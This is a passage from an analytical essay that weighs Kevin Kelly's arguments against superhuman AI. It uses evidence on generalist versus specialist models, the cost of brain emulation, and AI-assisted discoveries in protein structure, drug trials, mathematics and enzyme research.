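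Chollet also cited the no-free-lunch theorem. This annoyed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial because it means only that nobody can beat brute-force search on random instances of a problem.

Yudkowsky answered on 6 December in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that lets its owner reshape the world almost supernaturally. Yudkowsky called this a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's perspective, and added that the civilisation of 2017 would look like magic to someone from 1517. The chimpanzee example supports his side better, because people in 1517 had much the same brains as people in 2017. The two civilisations differ in their accumulated knowledge and tools, which is where Chollet said human intelligence mostly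 resides.

Yudkowsky explained what he meant by generality on Harris's podcast in 2018. In MIRI's transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*, he said that bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. People can even work on the Moon, which is very unlike where they evolved. He thought the key was the ability to learn things that natural selection had not built in. On this account, generality is a matter of degree, although he saw a sharp jump between chimpanzees and humans.

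This definition is much better than the one Kelly attacked, because a mind can meet it without being equally good at everything. It also makes Kelly's claim about human origins less important. Natural selection shaped the brain for a narrow purpose, but it also produced an unusually wide ability to learn.

Yudkowsky's example for machines was DeepMind's step from AlphaGo to AlphaZero. AlphaGo could learn only Go. To make AlphaZero, DeepMind removed the knowledge of human games and the features its engineers had written by hand for the Go board. The resulting design was simpler and could also learn chess. Within a day it matched, and possibly surpassed, chess programs that people had spent years improving with special-purpose code, though Yudkowsky mentioned a dispute over whether its opponent had been playing at full strength.

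AlphaZero shows that a general way of learning can beat years of work on a specialised design. It doesn't quite refute Kelly, because DeepMind ran the learning process afresh for chess, and the resulting system played only chess. Kelly could say that a general method had produced specialists. A better test would compare a specialised system with a single model that can also do many other things.

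### A specialist against a later generalist

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports something close to that test. It compares several of the company's models at contests in which entrants write programs to solve hard puzzles. One was o1, a general language model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error with rewards.

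OpenAI gave o1 extra training on hard programming problems to make o1-ioi, a specialist model for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils. Engineers also designed a strategy for it by hand. They split each problem into its scored parts and had the model write 10,000 programs for each part. Software then grouped the programs that behaved alike on test inputs, ranked the groups and chose up to 50 programs to submit. The later general model, o3, had no hand-designed strategy of this kind.

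The researchers also simulated contests from Codeforces, a website where programmers compete for ratings.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full hand-made strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Fifty programs picked at random would have scored 156, so the selection strategy added nearly 60 points. The model reached 362 points, just over the threshold for a gold medal, only when the researchers let it submit 10,000 programs per problem. On the same problems, o3 later scored 395.64 with the normal limit of 50. The researchers sampled 1,024 programs per problem and simply submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation.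 They found that o3 had learned some of the engineers' techniques on its own, such as writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of its faster one.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generality, because o3 had much more training than o1. The version that attempted the olympiad problems was later still and had fresher training data, although the contest took place after that data ended. The scores therefore can't show how much of o3's performance came from being general and how much from being newer. They do show that specialising o1 added 541 rating points, much as Kelly would expect, and that the next general model scored another 510 points higher without the specialised strategy. By the usual rating formula, a 510-point lead means finishing ahead about 95 per cent of the time.

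Specialising a model still helped in 2026. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained two general models from the same Nvidia family on programming problems. With one attempt per problem, the small model scored 48.5 per cent of the available points on the 2025 olympiad, up from 21.7 per cent before the training. The large general model, without this training, scored 45.5 per cent, though it uses about 18 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) at each step.

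But GLM-5.2, a general model from another developer, scored 66 per cent without any of this training, beating both of Nvidia's specialists. Ficek and colleagues then used its solutions to train a better version of their own large model. They ran that version during the 2026 olympiad, with a hand-designed strategy and up to 760 high-end chips. It scored 535.4 points, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and the organisers did not supervise it.

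Kelly's maxim is therefore fairly good advice for an engineer with one model and one contest to win, but a poor guide to what the next general model will be able to do. It also implies that each specialist lost some ability elsewhere. Ficek and colleagues tested their specialists only on programming, so their results can't confirm or refute that.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The argument resurfaced in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his reasons and the public reply from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

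LeCun thought human intelligence seems general only to humans. His main example was chess, which he said humans "suck" at because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves. But robots still could not do things that any cat can do.

Hassabis answered that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that, in practice, the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he said that brains and the large models behind current AI are approximately Turing machines, so in theory they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that humans, who evolved to hunt and gather, had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

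The appeal to Turing machines is the weaker part of this reply, because Kelly had objected in 2017 that no real computer has unlimited time or memory. The invention of chess is much better evidence. Humans did not evolve to invent board games or jet aircraft, so the ability that let them do so must extend far beyond the problems it evolved to solve.

LeCun and Hassabis hardly disagreed about the facts. Both accepted that human minds are limited, that they favour some problems over others, and that they can learn a great many things. They disagreed about whether to call that "general". LeCun's position doesn't rule out superhuman AI. He had argued before that people would stay in charge even if AI became far more capable than they were, which is a claim about how dangerous such AI would be. The two also partly agreed about existing systems. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that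 Hassabis considered them "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, and that both men thought large language models would not lead there.

LeCun developed his side the following month in a paper he co-wrote, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). He and his colleagues say that even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Like Hoel, they cite the no-free-lunch theorem. They also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This is a good reason not to aim for an AI that can do literally anything, but it is no objection to an AI that does everything people do for a living, because the number of those tasks is finite.

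The paper's more practical evidence comes from machine learning. Training one network on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, but it can do harm when they compete for the network's capacity. The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry, and its example is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which succeeded at predicting protein structures because its designers concentrated on that one problem.

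Goldfeder and colleagues allow, however, that a single system could match the specialists if it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending each query to a part of itself that handles that kind of work, as some large models already do. A general-purpose mind built that way would be consistent with their argument but would contradict Kelly's.

The goal they propose is even harder to reconcile with Kelly's view. They want AI that can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't, and they would measure it by how fast it learns. This is close to Yudkowsky's 2018 account of generality, with a superhuman standard added. They share Kelly's premise that human minds are specialised, but they use it to argue for building such AI.

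### A generalist that uses specialists

The exception for routing leads to a simpler way around Kelly's trade-off, which is for a general system to hand jobs to specialised tools instead of doing every job itself. Harris told Yudkowsky that the calculator in his phone is already superhuman at arithmetic, so any general AI that has the calculator will be too. Kaura expected a generalist to make better use of specialists' results than slow human brains could.

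Whether this avoids the trade-off depends on how hard it is to hand over the job. Using a calculator is easy, because the system only has to detect that it needs a sum and enter it, but other jobs are harder to pass on. Suppose the system picks the right tool and describes the problem correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the tool is then right 99 per cent of the time. Together they succeed about 94 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the tool does when an expert uses it. Kelly's maxim holds in that narrow sense. But if people succeed 80 per cent of the time at each of a hundred such jobs, the system and its tools do better than people at all of them.

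The main difficulty is with problems that no existing tool can solve or that the coordinator misunderstands. A system that can write programs can make some of the missing tools itself. OpenAI's o3 did this on a small scale when it wrote a simple program to check its own work. Writing programs helps much less with jobs such as calming an angry customer.

Kelly had foreseen systems of this kind. He borrowed Marvin Minsky's description of the human mind as a society of minds, and predicted that engineers would combine different kinds of thinking into societies more complex than people. These would solve problems that people can't, and he expected that "some will want to call them superhuman". He wouldn't call them that himself, because he thought people would still be better at many things. But if the human mind is a society of specialists and still counts as one mind, a machine made of specialists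 should count as one too. In that case, the trade-off between generalists and specialists doesn't support his prediction that "no one entity" will do everything better than people.

The trade-off may still affect how fast AI improves. A reader of Kaura's post argued that if a capable mind has to be a complicated combination of many specialised parts, engineers will improve the parts one by one. AI would then progress gradually, across many different systems in many places, without any one suddenly leaping ahead. This argument uses Kelly's idea better than he did, because it challenges the forecast of an intelligence explosion without claiming that general machines are impossible.

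The strength of the objection depends on how much of the ability lies in the separate parts and how much in a core they share. The results for o3 suggest that the core matters a lot. With no special strategy for either task, o3 did better than o1 at programming contest puzzles and scored 22.8 percentage points higher at repairing faults in real software. This is only modest evidence that one improvement can raise many abilities at once, because both tasks involve programming and OpenAI has since said that the repair benchmark is no longer a good measure of coding ability.

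## The cost of reproducing human thought in silicon, from 2017

Kelly's third counter-claim is that cost will limit emulation, which means reproducing a human brain's workings on other hardware. He argued that computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited memory and time, so human-like thought at human speed needs human-like "wet tissue". He added that a baby is a cheaper way to produce such thought.

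Kelly is right that computers need time and memory and that emulation takes a lot of resources. But it doesn't follow that reproducing human thought requires the same material as the brain, and most of the resource use has little to do with the material.

### What the Church–Turing thesis covers

Kelly dates the underlying theory to 1950, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published it independently in 1936. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains, a "computer" was then a person who did calculations by rote. Turing described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one step at a time. The thesis is that such a machine can compute every function a person could compute with pencil and paper by following exact instructions, without any insight. Turing also showed that a single universal machine can do the work of any other machine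 whose description is on its tape.

The Church-Turing thesis is about which functions a machine can compute, not how fast it can compute them. Kelly is right about that, but he grants his opponents too much when he accepts that people could emulate human thinking "in any matrix" if time and memory didn't matter. The philosopher John Searle also thought the thesis settled this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Church's and Turing's arguments don't support claims about simulating brains. Whether a computer can simulate a brain depends on physics, for instance on whether approximating continuously varying quantities is good enough.

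A later and stronger thesis does cover speed. In the version that the computer scientist Andrew Yao gave in 2003, if any device can compute a function in T(n) steps for an input of size n, a Turing machine can do it in

T(n)ᵏ

steps, where k is a fixed number for that problem. Computer scientists call this a polynomial slowdown. If k is 2, a job of 1,000 steps becomes a job of a million. That is mild compared with an exponential slowdown, which could turn 1,000 steps into a number of steps with about 300 digits.

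This extended thesis is a claim about the physical world and may be false, since quantum computers might be an exception. Even if it is true, it doesn't guarantee that a computer could reproduce human thought in real time. If a second of thought takes 10¹⁵ steps and simulating it takes the square of that number, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need more than 30,000 years to simulate that second.

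But the absence of a guarantee does not show that only brain-like tissue can reproduce human thought. Kelly would have to show that every other material is too slow, however much engineers improve it. If a silicon copy of a brain runs 100 times too slowly, hardware that is 100 times faster makes up the difference. Modern computers run old console games this way. They use many extra steps to translate the console's instructions, but they are fast enough that the games still run at normal speed. Yao drew a similar lesson from the extended thesis, that engineers can in principle make computers more efficient just by improving the technology behind existing designs.

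How much faster the hardware has to be is a question about brains, and computing theory can't answer it.

### How much computing a brain does

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI might match people. He measured computation in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication.

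Carlsmith's preferred method estimates how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to do the same tasks. The brain has some 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. If each passes on about one signal a second, and a model needs between 1 and 100 operations to handle each signal, the rough total is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. He also made estimates by scaling up from artificial systems that do the work of the retina or the visual cortex, but he trusted those less, partly because nobody knows everything the visual cortex does.

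| | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Nvidia V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 | 10¹⁴ |
| More likely than not enough, according to Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra, an AI chip from 2025 (16-bit arithmetic) | about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Less than a 10 per cent chance that the brain needs more, according to Carlsmith | 10²¹ |

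A single recent chip therefore exceeds Carlsmith's central estimate, although it falls far short of the top of his range. He warned that the numbers are back-of-the-envelope calculations and that neuroscientists don't agree on them. He also assumed that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough, and that the right software exists.

Memory is a bigger problem than arithmetic. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that a simple model of a mouse brain needs one to two terabytes of memory. A Blackwell Ultra is easily fast enough for the arithmetic but holds only 288 gigabytes, so it would take four to seven of them just to store the model. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who led that project, estimates that a mouse brain would take about 20 chips and a human brain about 20,000. He puts the arithmetic for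 the human brain at about 10¹⁹ operations a second, which is 10,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. His arithmetic estimate for the mouse is at least 50 times the one in the report.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China published a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, 86 billion, on about 14,000 chips. It ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. Schons attributes the delay mainly to the chips waiting for signals from one another. This is roughly the problem Kelly predicted for a machine built so differently from a brain. But improvements in hardware have closed gaps of about this size many times before, and each of those chips had only one eighteenth of the memory of a Blackwell Ultra.

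The Fudan model also wasn't a copy of anyone's brain. The researchers guessed its wiring from scans far too coarse to show single neurons, and gave each neuron a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one has.

### The price of the data

Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that produces the same behaviour as a brain through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. To build one, researchers need a map of the brain's wiring, which they get by slicing and photographing a dead brain. They also need recordings from living brains to learn how neurons behave.

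| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Whole nervous system, in ten animals |
| Fruit fly | about 166,000 with nerve cord | Whole nervous system, male and female |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons, few of them fully checked |
| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 cells fully checked at its release |

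The most recent map, of the male fly, took a ten-year partnership to produce. Januszewski and Jain (2026) call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons in *A connectomics milestone*. Mapping the cubic millimetre of mouse brain took nine years, according to Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see* (2025). A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger (NIH BRAIN Initiative, *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*).

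Most of the cost of mapping a brain is paying people to correct the software's mistakes in tracing neurons. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that photographing a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the result another $7–21 billion. The price has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map, in today's money, to about $100 per neuron in recent work on small animals. Google's newest tracing software cuts the human checking by a factor of about 80, and other researchers swell the tissue with a polymer so that cheaper microscopes can see the connections. Schons now expects a first mouse map to cost a few hundred million dollars. He multiplies by a thousand for the size of the human brain and gets about $100 billion for the first human map.

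A map of a brain's wiring isn't enough to emulate it. Researchers finished the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, and 1980s computers could have run a simple model of 300 neurons, but nobody has a good emulation of the worm because researchers don't know the strength and timing of its connections well enough. The best recordings cover about half of its neurons for a few minutes, in worms that can't move. Recordings of freely crawling worms cover less than a third because the worms twist so much. The most successful fly model, from 2024, reproduced the brain activity behind feeding and grooming fairly well, but only with most of the virtual brain switched off, and it couldn't fly or learn. Models also mostly leave out hormones and other chemicals that change how neurons respond, and Zanichelli and colleagues write that nobody knows which of these details matter.

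Kelly thought the body mattered too, and pointed to the nerves of the gut. He may be right, but that doesn't rule out silicon either, since some worm models already include a simulated body moving through a simulated world. Simulating the extra detail would take more computation.

The data are therefore the largest cost by far. If a human emulation needs 20,000 chips at $50,000 each, the hardware would cost $1 billion. Schons guesses that the whole project would cost tens of billions and could succeed by the late 2040s, but he says he could be wrong by a factor of ten on the cost and by 20 to 50 years on the date. His guess assumes that mapping gets much cheaper, because by his own figures a human map at today's prices would cost more than the whole project. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also predicts success in a few decades, while Januszewski and Jain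 write only that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach".

Kelly's prediction that cost would hold back emulation has been right so far. But the main expense is finding out what is inside a brain, and researchers would have the same expense if they wanted to copy a particular brain in living tissue. A baby is cheap because its brain grows its own wiring, so nobody has to know how to wire it. However, a baby needs about twenty years before it can do an adult's work, and nobody can copy the resulting adult, whereas the owner of an emulation could run a second one for the price of the chips.

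### Machines that don't copy people

The main reply to Kelly, made in the "organic lunches" rebuttal, is that a dangerous AI doesn't need to think like a human. Kelly's essay illustrates this well when he points out that the first aircraft designers were inspired by flapping wings but ended up with propellers and fixed wings, a way of flying unknown in nature. An exact mechanical copy of a pigeon would still be extremely expensive, but this has never made air travel expensive. In the same way, the cost of copying a brain shows little about the cost of getting a machine to do the brain's work. Carlsmith also notes that the brain's way of doing a task need not be the most efficient.

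This reply shows that superhuman AI doesn't depend on Kelly's third claim being false, so the claim no longer supports his case against a takeover, even if it's true. The reply took more faith to accept in 2017 than it does now. Emulation was the route to human-level AI that needed the fewest new ideas, because people already knew that a brain's design works. Anyone who gave up on emulation had to trust that engineers would find another design. Companies have since built language models that can do many kinds of work without any map of a brain.

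The cost of emulation also matters to people who worry about AI, because some of them had hoped that emulations could provide large amounts of trusted human thinking during the development of superintelligence. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines this hope. If Kelly is right about the cost, emulations will probably come too late to do this.

Both sides accept that minds in silicon may be very unlike human minds. Kelly welcomes the difference, while writers on AI risk fear that such minds won't share human values. Both can be right, because Kelly is mainly talking about methods and the others about goals. For example, a program that finds new medicines by reasoning no chemist can follow is welcome as long as its goal is to cure people.

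But Kelly's third claim gives him a reason to expect AIs to have strange goals as well. If human thought depends on human tissue and a human body, human feelings such as pity presumably do too, and a silicon mind wouldn't have them unless somebody found a way to add them. Kelly agreed that engineers should give AIs values that match human ones, but his own argument suggests that this will be hard.

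### Whether language models think like people

Kelly predicted that big, complex AIs running on "dry silicon" would have unhuman-like minds. Large language models now run on silicon, without brain tissue or anything that works much like it, and they can hold a conversation or explain a joke in ordinary English. They learn by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous amount of human writing.

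One argument for calling language models' output human-like thought is that people judge whether a colleague has understood a problem by what she says about it, without inspecting her neurons. By that test, a model often seems to understand too. Its training may also encourage something like human reasoning, because following an argument is a good way to predict how it continues. The models also answer within seconds, so they meet Kelly's condition that the thinking has to work in real time.

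The case against is that different processes can produce the same output. A schoolchild and a computer both get 95 when they add 36 and 59, but the child carries a one and the computer works in binary. Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up, whereas a true emulation would either remember the event or report that it couldn't. A diary contains far too little information to reveal the brain that wrote it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) calls modern AI architectures fundamentally different from brains.

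The diary example shows convincingly that such a model isn't a copy of the writer. It is weaker evidence about human-like thinking in general, because people also invent childhood memories, and a model trained on millions of writers has much more to learn from than one diary. A better test is whether a model makes the same mistakes as people when given something new. Models often make mistakes that no person would make, which suggests that at least part of the process is different.

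Language models have largely refuted Kelly's premise that human-like thinking needs human-like tissue, if "human-like" describes what a mind can say and do. If it describes the process inside, as his phrase "thought process" suggests, they neither refute the premise nor support it. A language model differs from a brain in design as well as material, so its strangeness may come entirely from its design. To test whether the tissue itself matters, researchers would have to run a brain's design on silicon and see whether it thinks like a person, which they can't yet afford to do.

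## Discoveries made with AI since 2020 and what they show about thinking alone

Kelly's fifth counter-claim is that intelligence is only one factor in progress, because discoveries also need data and experiments. When he first argued this in 2008, there were hardly any AI discoveries to test it against. There are now several, and they differ a lot in how much they relied on reasoning, existing data and new experiments.

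### AlphaFold and fifty years of structures

Kelly mocked a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding within hours. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did something similar in November 2020 at CASP, a contest in which entrants predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Its median accuracy score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory result. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a typical protein in minutes, while a laboratory may need months or years to work it out.

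AlphaFold starts by comparing a protein with related proteins in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together in evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one has to fit the other. A neural network predicts the protein's three-dimensional shape from many such pairs and from what it has learned from known structures.

AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven. Producing them again would cost about $17 billion, at a common estimate of $100,000 each. Training the network took about eleven days. DeepMind could train AlphaFold without new laboratory work only because other people had already spent half a century doing the experiments.

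Kelly can fairly cite this as an example of the "tons and tons of data" he said science would need. His opponents can answer that biologists had the same archive and could not solve the problem with it. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues, who built an open copy of AlphaFold called OpenFold, found good evidence for this answer. When they retrained it on only 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the data, it was almost as accurate. The archive held roughly that many structures by 2000, so a better idea might have solved the problem years earlier. But the 10,000 chains came from a later and more varied archive, OpenFold also used databases of protein sequences that were much smaller in 2000, and the computers of that time would have been far too slow.

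AlphaFold predicts the final shape of most single proteins, but it doesn't show how a protein folds into that shape. It is also much less useful for proteins that have no fixed shape or that switch between several. Knowing a protein's shape often isn't enough to tell what it does in a cell.

The AI in the scenario also had to design new proteins. In 2023 Joseph Watson and colleagues, many from David Baker's laboratory in Seattle, reported on RFdiffusion, a program that designs proteins to stick to a chosen target. About 19 per cent of the designs they tested worked. Suppose a device needed ten such parts, and designs succeed or fail independently. If the AI ordered one version of each part, the chance that all ten worked would be about one in 16 million. If it ordered 20 versions of each, the chance of getting at least one working version of every part would be about 86 per cent. Ordering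 many versions at once can therefore replace a lot of repeated attempts. But sticking to a target is much easier than assembling into a working machine, which the scenario required.

### Drugs in clinical trials

Medicine is a harder case for the idea that thinking alone is enough, because researchers have to test drugs on people. The role of software varies considerably among the drugs that companies describe as AI-designed or AI-discovered.

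| Drug and condition | What the software did | Clinical result |
|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181, obsessive-compulsive disorder | Helped design the molecule in under a year | Dropped after phase 1 |
| REC-994, a disorder of blood vessels in the brain | Picked out an existing compound | Dropped in 2025 after a 12-month phase 2 trial and longer follow-up |
| Rentosertib, a lung-scarring disease | Found the target and designed the molecule | Promising 12-week phase 2a trial in 71 patients, published in 2025 |
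| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Screened molecules, largely with physics simulations | Successful phase 3 results at 16 weeks, announced in December 2025 |

Phase 1 mainly tests whether a drug is safe, phase 2 looks for signs that it works, and phase 3 tests it on many more patients. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed phase 1 had succeeded, which is better than usual for the industry. Only four of ten had succeeded in phase 2, which is about average. Ten drugs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the difference is plausible, because a program can learn to design molecules that are safe and easy for the body to absorb, while whether blocking a particular protein helps patients depends on facts about the disease that may not be in any database.

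Insilico Medicine, the developer of rentosertib, took about 18 months to go from looking for a target to choosing a molecule. It chose the molecule in early 2021 and published the phase 2a results more than four years later, with larger trials still to come. Biology explains only part of that delay. Insilico announced the first phase 2 doses in June 2023 and published the results two years later, although each patient took the drug for only 12 weeks. Much of the remaining time went on finding patients, running the trial and reporting it, which better organisation could speed up.

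Suppose a drug takes four and a half years to design and seven and a half to test. If AI cuts the design time to one year, the total falls from 12 years to eight and a half, which makes the process 1.4 times as fast. Even instant design would make it only 1.6 times as fast. Choosing better drugs would help more, because most of those that enter trials fail. If two in ten succeeded instead of one in ten, companies would need half as many trials for each new medicine. *Think Twice* suggested that a better mind would save time by choosing better experiments, but the phase 2 results don't yet show this happening.

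### Mathematics, where nobody has to wait for a cell

A mathematician can prove a theorem without running an experiment, so Kelly's argument hardly applies to mathematics. But mathematics does show how much AI can achieve when the work is nearly all thinking.

The first big claim was false. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found published solutions the list's keeper had missed. The literature search was useful, but it produced no new mathematics.

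A year later the claims were much more serious. On 6 October 2026, in "Sharing AI progress in mathematics", OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, they include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is central to the study of which problems computers can solve even approximately. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. At that rate, all 4,000 attempts would take about 500 days one after another, but a company with enough chips can run them all in one afternoon. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased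 frontier AI model*.

Checking has gone more slowly. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number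 in the thousands. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell which kinds of problem the model is bad at.

A Lean check is strong evidence, but only for the statement written in Lean. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Its agents took about 88 hours to find it and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper, though Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, says the problem is "apparently" solved but the solution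 still has to be reviewed, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

Later in October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems. Its models produced the disproof on 16 October, and a Lean version followed the next day, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026). The company has also claimed a partial solution to a famous problem about the equations of particle physics, but five physicists are examining the 1,147-page proof, and no one else may see it until they finish.

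Many of these results are probably correct, because they have Lean versions. If most of the results are correct, a machine can now make many discoveries mostly by thinking, after learning from the work of human mathematicians. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accuse OpenAI of using their data and ideas on Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI denies.

Human understanding is now the slow part. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and, as a journal editor, would have rejected it. People need to understand a proof before they can build on it, but a program that can read a Lean proof might be able to build on it before people understand it.

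### The enzyme with the repeats

Biology has enormous public databases, so a great deal of thinking can happen before anyone needs a laboratory. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had discovered "a novel enzyme system" in this way. Scientists had told it to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

According to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026), about 950 copies of Claude searched more than 200,000 enzymes in 21 hours, picked out about 3,500 candidates and wrote reports on the best 20. One copy noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside an enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a tool for editing genes. Claude counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature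 for earlier descriptions of them. The enzyme was already known, but apparently nobody had recognised the importance of the DNA around it. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need weeks or months for a similar search.

Anthropic's scientists then did all the laboratory work. They found that the cell copies the repeats into a set of short RNAs, so the system might work a little like CRISPR. Nobody knows what it does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but preliminary and pointed out that they don't demonstrate gene editing.

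The claim that Claude discovered the system almost on its own is also disputed. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which The Irish Times reprinted from The New York Times, reports the doubts of Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen, who said his team had been sharing its research with Claude. He told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same and that he had put drafts of his dissertation into his private Claude account. He said the information might somehow have reached the model in training, or Anthropic's scientists might have known more and given more direction than the announcement suggests. He thought the second explanation more plausible, but said he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work on purpose.

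If either explanation is right, the 21 hours don't measure how long the discovery takes from scratch. They could still fairly measure the search itself, because anyone could have found the repeats in public data. Amodei said a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system, so people were already approaching this result without Claude.

The search cut one part of the work from perhaps months to a day, but it did not help with the next part, finding out what the system is for. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London said that most of the work is in getting from an "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge". This supports Kelly's argument fairly well, although an AI that finds better leads also saves laboratories from spending years on bad ones.

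### Amodei's forecast for biology

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay on what AI might do for the world if all goes well. He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, working much faster than people. He then asked how much this intelligence would achieve, and much of his answer resembles Kelly's.

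Amodei borrowed an idea from economics. Extra workers help a factory very little if it is short of machines, and he argued that extra intelligence also helps little when something else is scarce. He listed several such limits. Cells and animals take time to grow, some data don't exist yet, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, laws and habits restrict what people do, and nobody can break the laws of physics. He rejected the idea that a superhuman AI would transform the world in seconds or days.

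But he still forecast that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He thought this might include cures for most cancers and a doubling of the human lifespan. Besides analysing data, such an AI would plan experiments, invent new methods and direct people or robots in the laboratory. He also argued that intelligence finds ways around its limits over time. For example, a better measuring technique gets more out of every later experiment.

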